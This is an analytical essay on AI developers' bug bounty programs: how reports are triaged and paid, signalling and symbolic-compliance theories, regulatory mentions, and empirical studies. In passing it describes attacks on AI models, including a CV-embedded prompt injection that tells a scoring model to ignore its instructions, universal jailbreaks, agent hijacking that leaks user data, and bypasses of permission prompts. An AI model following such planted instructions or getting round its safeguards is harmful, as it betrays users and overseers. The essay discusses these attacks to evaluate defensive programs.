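# Do public bug bounties make AI developers safer, or mostly signal safety?

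## How bug bounties work and how AI developers use them

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws that meet published rules. Software companies have made such offers since the 1990s, mostly for security flaws, which are mistakes in code that let an attacker read private data, take over an account or run programs on someone else's machine. Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, now run bounties too. Some of these cover the same kinds of security flaws, while others pay for ways to make an AI model do something it should not.

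People outside an AI company know little about how safe its systems are beyond what the company publishes. A bug bounty is one possible source of external assurance, or evidence from outsiders about a developer's safety. External assurance is substantive when it can reveal serious failures and force a change, and symbolic when it looks like a check but doesn't change what the developer does. Observers disagree about which kind AI bounties mostly provide, and much of the disagreement depends on how the programs run and who makes decisions in them.

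Decipher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* identifies a magazine advertisement from the early 1980s as a forerunner of bug bounties, but it had few imitators. In October 1995 the browser company Netscape offered rewards for bugs in test versions of its Navigator 2.0. According to Newsbytes' *netscape rewards bug finders* (1995), only the first person to report a bug could win, the top prize was $1,000, and Netscape itself decided which security bugs were significant. Netscape's motives look mixed. Dark Reading's *The Bug Bounty Model* credits a technical support engineer, Jarrett Ridlonghafer, with designing the program, but the vice president of marketing praised it to Newsbytes, and Safari Books Online's *Implementation Flaws* links it to front-page stories about Netscape's bugs that had shaken public confidence. The idea caught on only after 2004, when Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox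 browser, began offering $500 for critical flaws. Mozilla's *Milestone* (2013) dates the first payments to 14 September of that year. By 2016 Dark Reading counted more than 600 public programs. OpenAI (2023) announced its first bounty on 11 April 2023, less than five months after releasing ChatGPT. Pringle (2023) reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* that a day later more than 500 people had signed up and OpenAI had accepted 14 flaws.

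### The life of a report

Most AI developers run their bounties through a platform, usually HackerOne or Bugcrowd. These companies host a client's rules, receive reports and handle the rewards. For clients who pay for it, the platform's staff also do the first check of each report.

A flaw in Meta's AI chatbot shows how a company handles a bug report. Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security testing firm AppSecure, found it in December 2024. Users can edit an earlier prompt to get a different answer, and Meta's servers gave each prompt and answer an identifying number. When Hodkasia changed the number, the servers sent back somebody else's conversation (TechRadar, *Bug that would expose user AI prompts and responses patched*). He reported the flaw on 26 December, and Meta deployed a fix on 24 January 2025 and paid him $10,000. The public learned of the flaw that July from TechCrunch's *Meta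 fixes bug that could leak users' AI prompts and generated content* (2025).

Researchers choose where to look within the program's scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw the company will pay for. The rules also limit their methods. For example, the rules Anthropic posted in May 2026 forbid researchers from breaking into other people's accounts, tricking its employees, or exploiting a flaw further than needed to prove it exists. Researchers who follow the rules usually get safe harbour, a promise that the company will not take legal action against them.

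Researchers then submit a written report. Anthropic wants each report to cover one flaw and include steps its staff can repeat and a working demonstration. It closes theoretical reports that come from automated scanners or AI systems.

The next step is triage, which means checking whether a report is real, new and serious before anyone fixes anything. HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side* explains that if the company has bought the service, the platform's analysts do the first round and weed out invalid and repeated reports. The remaining reports go to the company, which can overrule the analysts. HackerOne's *Report States* lists the possible verdicts. "Informative" covers reports that are accurate but call for no action, often because the company has accepted the risk, so a company can agree with a researcher and change nothing. "Duplicate" covers flaws that someone else reported earlier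 and flaws that the company already knew about. In the second case, HackerOne encourages companies to explain how they knew but does not say they must. The verdict also affects the researcher's public reputation score, which rises seven points for a flaw that the company resolves and falls five for a report with no valid issue and ten for spam.

The company then rates the bug's severity. *HackerOne Process*, an internal handbook at the code-hosting firm GitLab, tells staff to "trust but verify" the platform's work and to calculate a CVSS score. CVSS is an industry formula that rates a bug from 0 to 10 based on how easy an attack would be and how much damage it would do. Staff also set a due date for the fix.

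Severity largely determines the payment. Salesforce, for example, pays from a table at the rate in force on the day of submission, according to its *Achieve Success with Your Vulnerability Report*. Anthropic pays only the first person to send a reproducible report, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause, so two researchers can do equally good work and only the first to report gets paid.

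The company's engineers fix the flaw on the company's timetable. On HackerOne, the original researcher may get to test the fix, and if the flaw can still be exploited, the report goes back into the queue. Anyone who later finds a way around the fix has to file a new report.

Publication is the last step, and it does not always happen. The usual norm is coordinated disclosure, which means publishing a flaw only after the developer has had time to fix it. OpenAI (2025) asks researchers to keep a flaw confidential while it works on a fix, and then agrees a publication timeline with them. Anthropic asks them not to reveal even that the flaw exists until it gives written permission. OpenAI generally adds flaws to the CVE list, a public catalogue of known software flaws, only if they are in software it distributes to users, not on its own servers. A flaw like the one Hodkasia found would therefore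 probably not have been listed if it had been in ChatGPT.

After a researcher submits a report, the company whose product has the flaw decides whether the report is valid, how serious the problem is, how much to pay and when to fix it. Anthropic's rules, for example, leave the judgment of validity to its "sole discretion". This is normal in the industry, and it is practical because only the company can see its own code and everyone else's reports. But it means that nobody outside the company judges the flaws that outside researchers find.

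### Disclosure policies, hired testers and private programs

A vulnerability disclosure policy sets rules for reporting flaws but doesn't promise payment. HackerOne's *VDP vs BBP* compares it to the "see something, say something" slogan because it tells people who come across a problem where to report it and assures them that they won't face legal action. HackerOne's *Bug Bounty vs. VDP* adds that unpaid programs can cover a wider range of systems but attract less attention. Companies often run both. Anthropic ran an unpaid program alongside its bounty until May 2026, when it closed the unpaid one to new reports and directed everyone to the bounty (Anthropic, 2026).

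In a penetration test, a company hires a team to search agreed systems for weaknesses over an agreed period. The company pays the testers whether or not they find anything, and knows that somebody competent has looked. A bounty doesn't guarantee that anyone competent will look, because researchers choose their own targets based on pay and how interesting the problems are. NCC Group's *Pentesting v Red Teaming v Bug Bounty* lists whether a bounty can replace a penetration test among the most common questions, and warns that a company needs a trained team to sort incoming reports.

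Red teaming means attacking a whole set of defences as an adversary would. AI developers also use the term for deliberate attempts, by staff or contractors, to make a model misbehave. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes red teaming and the bug bounty as separate defences, and reports thousands of hours of red teaming on prompt injection alone. In November 2026 OpenAI said it would bring in researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, to attack its systems with the help of its own models. A developer with no bounty may still have had a lot of outside testing, so the fair measure of a bounty is what it adds to the work of hired testers.

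Bounties can be public or private. Anyone who accepts the rules can report to a public program. In a private one, the company picks the participants, usually from applicants, and often has them sign a confidentiality agreement.

### Flaws in code and flaws in model behaviour

The Meta leak came from a flaw in code. The servers returned a conversation without checking that it belonged to the person requesting it. An engineer can add the missing check, and anyone can confirm the repair by trying the same method again.

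Prompt injection, in which a model follows text planted by an attacker as if its user had written it, is harder to fix. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives a mild example. A recruiter uses a language model to score job applications, and one candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers learned to stop that attack with parameterised queries, which pass text to a database so that it can never run as a command. Developers can't build the same barrier into a language model, because it receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes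 next. They can train the model to favour the real instructions, mark off the untrusted text, or restrict what the model has permission to do. These measures make an attack less likely or less damaging, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers eliminated SQL injection in well-built sites.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Safeguards are the training, filters or monitoring meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, but is normally the victim in a prompt injection. Some jailbreaks are harmless, such as getting ChatGPT to use rude language, which OpenAI (2026) says does not merit a reward. Developers worry far more about a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across a whole set of dangerous questions,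 such as those about biological weapons.

Bounty rules were developed for flaws in code, and they fit model behaviour awkwardly. HackerOne marks a report as resolved when nobody can reproduce the flaw any more. But the same attack may work on a model on some attempts and fail on others, and further training may cut the success rate without bringing it to zero. To deal with this, OpenAI pays for prompt injections only if they work at least half the time. In 2023 it excluded model behaviour from its bounty almost entirely. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quotes its explanation that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That is a fair description of the engineering but a weaker reason not to pay for reports, and OpenAI has since started paying for some of them.

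### Three kinds of program at AI developers

Security bounties pay for flaws in code and infrastructure. Examples include OpenAI's 2023 program and Anthropic's public bounty, which directs jailbreak reports to a separate email address. Meta covers its AI products under a much older company-wide program. According to Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025), that program received nearly 10,000 reports in 2024 and paid more than $2.3 million in rewards, across all Meta products. OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026 and added bonuses for well-documented reports, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

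Safety or abuse bounties pay for reports of harmful behaviour that may involve no conventional security flaw. OpenAI opened one to the public in March 2026. It covers, for example, planted text that hijacks an AI agent (a model that browses or acts on a user's behalf) and makes it leak the user's data, and tricks for evading account bans. It does not cover jailbreaks on their own. OpenAI's security and safety bounty teams triage reports together and can move them between the two programs.

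Invitation-only tests of safeguards pay selected people to look for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited applications in the summer of 2024 to attack an unreleased safeguard system, and described the program as in line with voluntary commitments Anthropic had made through the White House and the G7. A jailbreak counted as universal if it drew answers to a set number of specific harmful questions. In May 2025, Anthropic ran another round against an updated version of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says that it limited entry to give participants timely feedback. OpenAI (2026) turned a similar test for biological risks into a permanent private program in July 2026, with an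 application form and a confidentiality agreement. These tests are more like a red team paid by results than Netscape's open invitation, because the developer sets the target and chooses the attackers.

### What "improving safety practice" could mean

There are four outcomes that a bounty might produce, and a program can succeed at one and fail at the next.

The easiest result to count is the number of valid reports of flaws the developer did not know about. Companies like to publish such figures, but a total of all reports received can also include invalid reports and flaws the developer already knew about.

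Counting the flaws fixed is a stricter standard. A flaw in code is fixed when the attack no longer works. Flaws in model behaviour may have no complete repair, so fixing one has to mean something like measurably reducing how often the attack succeeds.

A bounty might also change development habits, so that engineers stop making a certain kind of mistake. SQL injection became rare on websites after a change like this. David C puts its peak at around 2010, and a decade of breaches then led to safer defaults. In a small example from AI, Anthropic warns researchers in its bounty rules that it is working on a general fix for ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its programming tool, and will probably close new reports of them as duplicates. If that fix works, it will remove a whole family of flaws and Anthropic will pay for fewer reports, so a drop in paid reports can mean that a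 product has become safer.

The public cares most about how much harm a bounty program prevents, but this is also the hardest result to observe. It depends on rediscovery, which is when a second party, such as an attacker, finds the same flaw. If no attacker would ever have found a flaw, fixing it prevented no harm. In the Meta case, a researcher found a serious flaw and the company fixed it in 29 days. Meta found no sign that anyone had abused the flaw, but that does not show whether someone else would have exploited it later if it had not been fixed. Outsiders also rarely learn whether engineers went on to look for the same missing check in other products.

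## Two views of what bounties do, and what each predicts

Nobody can directly observe the harm that a bounty prevents, so arguments about bounties usually start from incentives. On the safety view, a large and varied crowd paid for results will find dangerous flaws that a company's own staff would miss. On the signalling view, a company can open a bounty, take credit for welcoming criticism, and keep building its products as before.

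Both views can be true of one program, and one person can hold both. Katie Moussouris created Microsoft's first bounties in 2013 and helped the Pentagon start its own in 2016. She now runs Luta Security, which helps companies deal with bug reports, and she severely criticizes the way many companies use bounties. In the podcast interview *Katie Moussouris on Bug Bounties* (Wittes, Moussouris and Patja, 2024), she gives examples that support each view.

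### Why a crowd might find more

Few employees test a product, and they often share assumptions about how people will use it that attackers may not share. A public bounty brings in people with other skills and habits. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) tried to measure how much that helps in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*. The title comes from a saying by the programmer Eric Raymond, which means roughly that if enough people look, any given bug will be easy for somebody to find.

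They begin with an earlier theory by Brady and colleagues. What researchers type, click or send when testing software depends on what they know, so each person runs it under slightly different conditions, and some bugs appear only under certain conditions. Once people have tried everything they know how to try, further bugs get much harder for them to find, because they can't easily acquire a different set of skills. A newcomer with different skills can still find other bugs easily.

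Maillart and colleagues turn this into a simple model. The probability of each further discovery in a program is a fixed fraction, β, of the probability of the one before:

P(k+1) = β × P(k), with β less than 1.

If β were one half and the first bug were certain, the second would have a probability of 1/2, the third 1/4 and the fourth 1/8. But harder bugs tend to pay more, so a researcher deciding whether to continue has to weigh the lower chance of finding another bug against the larger reward for it. The expected payoff is U(k) = P(k) × R(k), where R(k) is the total reward after k bugs.

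To test which effect is stronger, the study used the rewards that 35 public programs on HackerOne had paid by February 2016. Within a single program, total rewards grew in proportion to k^1.40, but the chance of reaching the kth bug fell in proportion to k^−1.85. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff proportional to k^−0.45, which is about 27% lower for a tenth bug than for a fifth. Researchers who moved between programs did better, because across all the programs the expected payoff grew in proportion to k^0.19, making it about 14% higher for a tenth bug than for a fifth. It therefore makes sense for researchers to take the bugs that suit them and move on, so a company that wants to keep finding flaws needs a steady supply of new researchers.

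Programs with more researchers did find more bugs. The number of bugs grew with the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so a program with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many bugs. This result is weaker than it looks because the data consist of rewards, so people who searched and found nothing seem to be missing. If so, every researcher counted necessarily found at least one bug. Famous companies may also attract more researchers and have more software to search. The data include no hired testers, so they can't show that a crowd beats a good team. The evidence that each individual's returns fall quickly is much stronger.

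Interest also fades with time. Finds per week fell roughly in proportion to time^−0.4 after a program's launch, so the rate after a year was about a fifth of the first week's. New programs drew researchers away from existing ones. In the simplest of Maillart and colleagues' statistical models, each launch was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at every program already running. They advise companies to recruit people who have never worked on the program and to direct attention to major updates, where new bugs are likely. AI developers have many chances to direct attention to updates because they release new models often. Recruiting newcomers is harder in an invitation-only program, because choosing the participants shrinks the pool.

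### Paying for results and learning from reports

A company with a bounty pays only for valid reports, so researchers go unpaid when a search fails. This is a good deal for the company, but Moussouris calls the researcher's work the worst job in the gig economy. She compares the researcher to an Uber driver who reaches the airport and gets nothing because another driver arrived first.

The low odds also affect who takes part. Moussouris said in Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software* that very few researchers can find the most serious flaws, and that most of those would rather have a contract or a full-time job. Others make a living from medium-risk bugs, which pay less but are easier to find. This is a problem for the diversity argument, because a large and varied crowd may still lack the few people a company most needs, unless the company offers enough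 money to draw them away from steadier work.

Money can also change when people report bugs, as it did at Microsoft. Before it paid for bug reports, the company already received 250,000 to 300,000 messages a year about possible bugs. But researchers who found bugs in a test version of Internet Explorer held them back until the final release, because Microsoft credited people in security bulletins and did not issue bulletins for test versions. Microsoft therefore had to patch those bugs after the public had started using the browser. Moussouris's team offered a bounty at the start of the test period, and the reports came in earlier. With this bounty, Microsoft paid mostly to get reports earlier, since the same people would have reported the same bugs anyway.

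Microsoft also paid for new exploitation techniques, which are general methods of turning a bug into a working attack. An attacker can reuse one technique with many bugs, so a defence against the technique protects against bugs that nobody has found yet. This is the strongest form of the claim that developers learn about whole classes of error from reports. Moussouris thinks they can learn this from ordinary reports too, if the company asks how each mistake got into the product. She told Wittes and colleagues that each bug is "a breadcrumb to the path to improving your processes".

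*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the safety view from code to model behaviour. Even thorough testing before release can miss dangers. Millions of people then use the model in ways the testers never tried, and some find problems by accident. A reward gives them a reason to tell the developer rather than post the result on social media. The post also urges AI companies to study whether their programs help, because they may make "negligible difference".

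Google describes its gains mostly in terms of activity. It reports in its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* that it paid more than $17 million to over 700 researchers across all its products in 2025, over 40% more than it paid in 2024. An invitation-only AI event in Tokyo produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or about $5,700 a report. Google takes the steady expansion of its programs over 15 years as a sign that they help keep users safe. That is somewhat reasonable, since a company is unlikely to keep raising its spending on reports its engineers find useless, but a company that valued the publicity would also keep spending.

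OpenAI counts its bounty among its defences against prompt injection, and Anthropic has paid people to attack a safeguard system before releasing it. A test at that stage can affect the decision to release, so it has a clearer way to prevent harm than a report on a product already in use. Anthropic also described its 2024 round as in line with voluntary commitments to governments, which is the kind of benefit that people who hold the signalling view have in mind.

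### When a bounty works as a signal

A customer can't easily tell whether an AI developer is careful, and careless developers have every reason to claim to be. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) studied the same problem in hiring, where workers know more about their own ability than employers do. In the standard version of the model, as set out in Kurlat and Scheuer's *Signaling to Experts*, education adds nothing to a worker's skill, but less productive workers find it harder to get. Employers can treat education as evidence of ability as long as less productive workers decide it isn't worth getting.

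The same condition applies to a bounty. It tells customers something about a developer only if careful developers can afford it and careless ones can't, or at least find that it doesn't pay. If B is the value of the better reputation that comes with a bounty, the condition is:

cost to a careful developer < B < cost to a careless developer.

In a hypothetical example, two developers each pay an average of $1,300 per valid report. Outsiders would find 50 valid flaws in the careful developer's products and 500 in the careless one's, so a bounty would cost the careful developer $65,000 and the careless one $650,000. If a better reputation is worth $300,000, only the careful developer opens a bounty, and customers can rely on it as a sign of care. If it is worth $2 million, both open one, because even the careless developer gains $1.35 million after paying for reports, and customers can't use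 the bounty to tell the two apart.

Changing the assumptions changes the result. In each row below, the better reputation is worth $2 million.

| Assumption | Cost to careful developer | Cost to careless developer | Who opens a bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,300 per report | $65,000 | $650,000 | Both |
| $5,000 per report | $250,000 | $2.5 million | Careful only |
| $1,300 per report, plus $10,000 to fix each flaw | $565,000 | $5.65 million | Careful only |
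| $1,300 per report, but the careless developer's rules exclude 90% of its flaws | $65,000 | $65,000 | Both |

At this reputational value, average rewards have to be above $4,000 before the careless developer drops out. Requiring developers to fix each flaw has the same effect, because repairs cost the careless developer, which has more flaws, much more. The last row is the most troubling for customers, because it shows a careless developer cutting its costs to match a careful one's. It can do this because it writes its own rules and judges the reports it receives. No reputational value will then separate the two developers, and customers would see the same reward table on both companies' websites.

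The developer's total cost matters less when outsiders can inspect the program. Kurlat and Scheuer study markets in which some buyers can assess quality directly and others must rely on the public signal. An experienced security engineer can recognise a weak program from its exclusions, while most customers only learn that the program exists.

However, a bounty can improve safety even if it is an uninformative signal. In Spence's model education is a waste, but a careless developer that pays for 500 valid reports and fixes all 500 flaws has made its products safer, even if it did so for publicity. The signalling model therefore supports only the conclusion that the existence of a bounty may be poor evidence that the developer is careful. To show that bounties do little for safety, critics also have to show that developers avoid the expensive parts, such as paying for reports of serious flaws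 and fixing those flaws.

Clubhouse, an audio chat app, is an example of a company that could afford a bounty without having much security behind it. When Moussouris found a flaw that let her stay in a chat room unseen, listening and speaking, the company had a bounty, 10 million users and $100 million in venture capital, but five employees and no security team. She spent several weeks trying to reach someone who could handle the report, then refused to use the bounty platform because its terms would have stopped her from publishing before a fix. After Clubhouse patched the flaw and she wrote about it, other people told her that they had reported it too, some nearly a year earlier, and that the company had ignored them.

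### Symbolic compliance

A company can end up with a bounty that signals safety without improving it, even if nobody planned it that way. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures, such as departments, policies and evaluation programs, partly because other people regard these as the marks of a proper organisation. They bring legitimacy and make funders and regulators less likely to ask awkward questions. Formal structures can also interfere with daily work, so organisations let the work diverge from them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Staff maintain the formal structures, work as they did before, and avoid close inspection of the differences between the two.

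Lauren Edelman applied a related idea to law in 1992. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but did not specify clearly what employers had to do to comply, and enforcement was weak. Employers responded by creating visible structures, such as equal-opportunity offices and anti-discrimination rules. These signaled good faith whether or not they changed anyone's chances of being hired. Edelman thought such structures could still have some effect, since the people who staff them may press for real change.

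AI safety has the same features that Edelman saw in employment law. Experts disagree about what makes a model safe enough, outsiders can rarely check, and a bounty is easy to see. Spence's model predicts that a company will open a bounty when the gain exceeds the cost. The theory of symbolic compliance predicts that companies will imitate what responsible companies do, so bounties should spread after official documents start to name them, even among companies that have never calculated the gain. Raising the price of a bounty would do little about this, but checking what happens to the reports would do more, because decoupling depends on nobody looking.

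### Bounties in place of security work

Moussouris calls the problem "bug bounty Botox". At the Black Hat security conference in 2022, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounty Botox*, she described companies that launch a bounty so they can say they have one, then use the platform's confidentiality terms to keep the bugs secret. She said these companies might pay for the bugs but were "not fixing them".

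Moussouris's criticisms don't all apply to the same companies. One concerns start-ups. Investors press them to hire developers and salespeople before security staff, so they open a bounty as a quick way to find their most obvious flaws. She accepts that a bounty will find those, but a five-person company has nobody free to fix them, and some flaws require redesigning the whole product. When start-ups ask her firm for help with a bounty, she first assesses their security work and usually has to tell them they aren't ready.

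Large companies have the staff, but they often fix each bug without asking why it happened. In Dark Reading's *Why Bug-Bounty Programs Are Failing Everyone*, she calls every bug "a symptom of an underlying disorder" in a company's security. A company that fixes only the individual bugs can keep paying for the same kind of mistake for years. She also told Computer Weekly that her firm often finds "a big pile of unfixed bugs" at publicly traded companies with plenty of money and security engineers, and that companies put off repairs that the public can't see.

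Zoom had a different problem. Its bounty was finding real flaws, but the company lacked the internal work needed to fix them. Before the pandemic, Zoom was using both major bounty platforms and could not keep up with the valid reports it received. When the pandemic began, the number of reports shot up. Luta Security worked with Zoom for about ten weeks, cut the backlog by 40%, mainly by getting the flaws fixed, and left behind a process for handling new ones.

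Few critics have seen as many programs from the inside as Moussouris. But she sells the service she says companies lack, and companies with a healthy bounty have less reason to hire her, so her clients probably include a disproportionate share of bad cases. Her account shows that empty and overwhelmed programs exist at companies of every size, but not how common they are, and none of her detailed examples involves an AI developer. She still wants companies to use bounties, to catch the bugs they miss after preventing and finding as many as they can themselves.

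### Governments and rating bodies that count bounties

In the signalling model, a bounty has reputational value only if somebody gives the developer credit for it. Governments began giving this credit for AI bounties in July 2023, when seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they commit to setting up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for the responsible disclosure of weaknesses, such as unsafe behaviour, or to including their AI systems in existing bug bounties.

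Because the commitment says "or", a company whose existing bounty covers only security flaws could meet it by adding its AI products to the list, without paying for any reports of unsafe model behaviour. The commitment also sets no minimum reward and no deadline for fixes. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), a report from the Associated Press, said that the commitments as a whole did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Edelman would expect symbolic compliance under these conditions. However, OpenAI had opened its bounty three months earlier, so it was not responding to the published commitments.

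The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes into more detail. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

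That chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), mentions bounties in two places and gives them different weight in each. Measure 3.5, on monitoring a model after release, lists "providing bug bounties" among 11 example methods, along with collecting user feedback and watching public forums. Companies that sign the code must consider the examples but need not adopt any particular one.

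The chapter's appendix on security is stricter. Its measures for checking network software include "competitive bug bounty programs" to encourage the public to test systems that are open to the internet, "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". Systemic risks are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. A company that leaves out the bounty must achieve the same objective another way and justify the substitute in its report to the EU's AI Office. A bounty is therefore close to the default for security flaws, but only a suggestion for flaws in model behaviour.

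A bounty alone would not satisfy Measure 3.5, which also requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. A company may not normally delay or block publication of these evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. These terms require more access and openness than bounties usually provide. HackerOne has a commercial interest in such rules. Its *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* matches the company's red teaming, vulnerability reporting and bounty services to the chapter's requirements.

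Rating bodies count bounties too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators, and bounties are one of the six indicators under risk assessment. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, explains, in terms close to Spence's, that investments in these programs "indicate openness and proactiveness toward risk identification". But its researchers also record each program's scope, rewards, response process and confidentiality terms, and they care mainly about flaws in model behaviour. For the July 2025 edition, the institute looked specifically for bounties on universal jailbreaks and found that only Anthropic was paying for them.

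By the 2026 edition, five of the nine companies had a bounty of some kind: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The researchers identified no public program at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. The four companies with the highest overall grades all have bounties, so having one is associated with better safety practice, as judged by the institute's reviewers. This may only be because large Western companies do more of everything on the list, and bounties also count towards the grade. A company can also have a bounty and still do badly on nearly everything else. xAI, whose bounty excludes model behaviour, received an F overall and scored below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no public bounty.

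Even expert readers can give bounties too much credit. The index's summary lists as one of Meta's achievements that its bounties "cover catastrophic risk factors", but the detailed table in the same document describes Meta's AI bounty as limited to privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data. The institute acknowledges it cannot verify what companies tell it.

But a bounty earns little credit from any one index. The overall grade averages six areas. If reviewers gave equal weight to the six indicators under risk assessment, going from the worst mark to the best on bounties would add about 0.12 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. For comparison, Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.38 points. Reviewers choose their own weights, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. The public mostly learns the overall letter grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities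 grow* (2026), for example, reported a C+ for Anthropic and a C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A better grade on this index alone would give a company little reason to open a bounty. The larger rewards probably come from customers and regulators, but nobody has a good estimate of those.

### Where the two views lead to different expectations

Motives are hard to establish from outside, but the two views also imply different facts about how programs run.

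| Question | If bounties mainly improve safety | If bounties mainly signal |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk do they remove? | Serious flaws become rarer, and attackers lose flaws they would have used | Outsiders keep reporting the same kinds of mistake |
| What do the rules exclude? | Developers extend the rules towards the most dangerous flaws | Developers leave out flaws that would be expensive or embarrassing |
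| What do researchers earn? | Payments are high enough to attract skilled people to serious flaws | Developers advertise large maximum rewards and pay small sums |
| What happens to valid reports? | Developers fix flaws quickly and look for the same mistake elsewhere | Reports pile up, or developers close them without changing anything |
| What do outsiders add? | They find flaws that staff, hired testers and automated tools missed | They mostly repeat what the developer already knew |
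| How long does secrecy last? | It ends soon after the fix | It continues after the fix, or covers flaws that nobody has fixed |

Low payments are especially hard to interpret. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* offers three possible explanations for why OpenAI had rewarded so few reports: the products have few flaws, few people are looking, or OpenAI is keeping payments down by rejecting reports. The author thinks the first is the most likely. But OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts and why, so outsiders can't tell from the payments alone which explanation is right.

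Exclusions can also have honest reasons. A developer that can't repair a certain kind of model behaviour gains less from paying for a thousand examples of it. An exclusion supports the signalling view mainly when the developer could act on the reports and the excluded flaws are among the most dangerous. A confidentiality agreement is a sensible precaution when it covers a working universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons, because publishing the jailbreak could help an attacker. Confidentiality is much harder to defend when it hides harm that has already happened, as when Uber used its bounty programme to pay off hackers who had stolen its users' data.

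Fix times are the hardest of the six for a company to explain away, although they don't reveal its motives either. Zoom wanted to fix the flaws reported to it but had a backlog, so for a time its program looked from outside much like one that existed for show. The unfixed flaws left its users exposed regardless of its motives.

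## What ordinary software shows about flaws found and risk removed

Bounties for AI models are too new to have a long track record, but software companies have paid for security flaws for decades, and economists and computer scientists have studied the results. Most of their studies count the flaws that outsiders report. Fewer test whether finding those flaws leaves attackers with less to exploit, and their results are much less certain.

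### What companies get for their money

In 2013 Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner published an early study of bug bounties for Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox browsers, covering three years of rewards. Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* (2020) converts their results to annual figures. Chrome paid about $177,000 a year for 167 reports, and Firefox paid about $240,000 for 63. Chrome received more reports even though it typically paid $1,000 for a serious flaw, compared with $3,000 at Firefox. Finifter and his co-authors attributed this to Chrome's larger crowd of researchers and wider range of rewards.

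Walshe and Simpson then collected their own data on 212 HackerOne programs and 99 Bugcrowd programs in the winter of 2018–19. The average HackerOne program paid out $230 a day, or about $84,000 a year, and could expect 156 valid reports in that time, at about $540 each. They estimated that hiring a software engineer in London cost $65,133 for the first year, so a year of bounties cost more than one engineer but less than two.

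The $84,000 in this comparison excludes the platform's fees and the staff time spent sorting reports, as Sridhar and Ng (2021) point out in *Hacking for good*. Walshe and Simpson also had no measure of how many flaws an engineer would find or prevent in a year, and they accept that this limits the comparison. An engineer can also repair flaws, but a bounty may bring in skills that nobody on the staff has.

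Walshe and Simpson estimate that an average program will uncover 13 critical flaws a year, but this is probably too high. The average reward for a critical flaw in their data was $7,924, so 13 would cost about $103,000, more than the average program spends in a year. Their severity figures come from reports that companies had agreed to publish, which may not be typical. *Making Markets for Information Security* (2022) finds that companies are significantly more likely to publish reports from their early days on HackerOne than later ones. Companies may publish early reports partly to advertise a new program, though they may also consider later flaws more sensitive.

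A few people also submit a large share of the reports. The top 100 researchers on HackerOne had submitted 40,690 of the site's roughly 72,000 reports when the platform advertised more than 200,000 hackers. A company could lose most of the large and varied crowd that the safety view relies on and still receive over half of its reports.

### Whether higher rewards bring better reports

If researchers respond strongly to money, a developer that offers small rewards will receive fewer reports than it could. Economists measure this response with an elasticity, the percentage change in supply for a 1% change in price. Sridhar and Ng estimated it from HackerOne's internal records of more than 50,000 valid reports between August 2014 and January 2020. Ng worked at HackerOne, which had an interest in showing that bounties work for companies with small budgets.

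One study of bug bounties found that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to rewards was between 0.1 and 0.2. The median program in its data received four valid reports a month, and it estimates that doubling the program's rewards would bring in only about half a report more. The study concludes that security researchers care a great deal about reputation, experience and doing good, so a small company can benefit from a bounty without paying much.

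Sridhar and Ng's estimate of the effect of reward size is less secure than their use of instrumental variables might suggest. This technique separates cause from coincidence by finding something that shifts the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Sridhar and Ng used news of data breaches to predict how many companies would start bounties, then tested whether new programs drew reports away from existing ones. But they had no such instrument for reward size. A company whose remaining flaws are hard to find may have to pay more to attract anyone, which would make high rewards look ineffective. They suspect that their figure is too low, because they could not account for how severe the flaws were.

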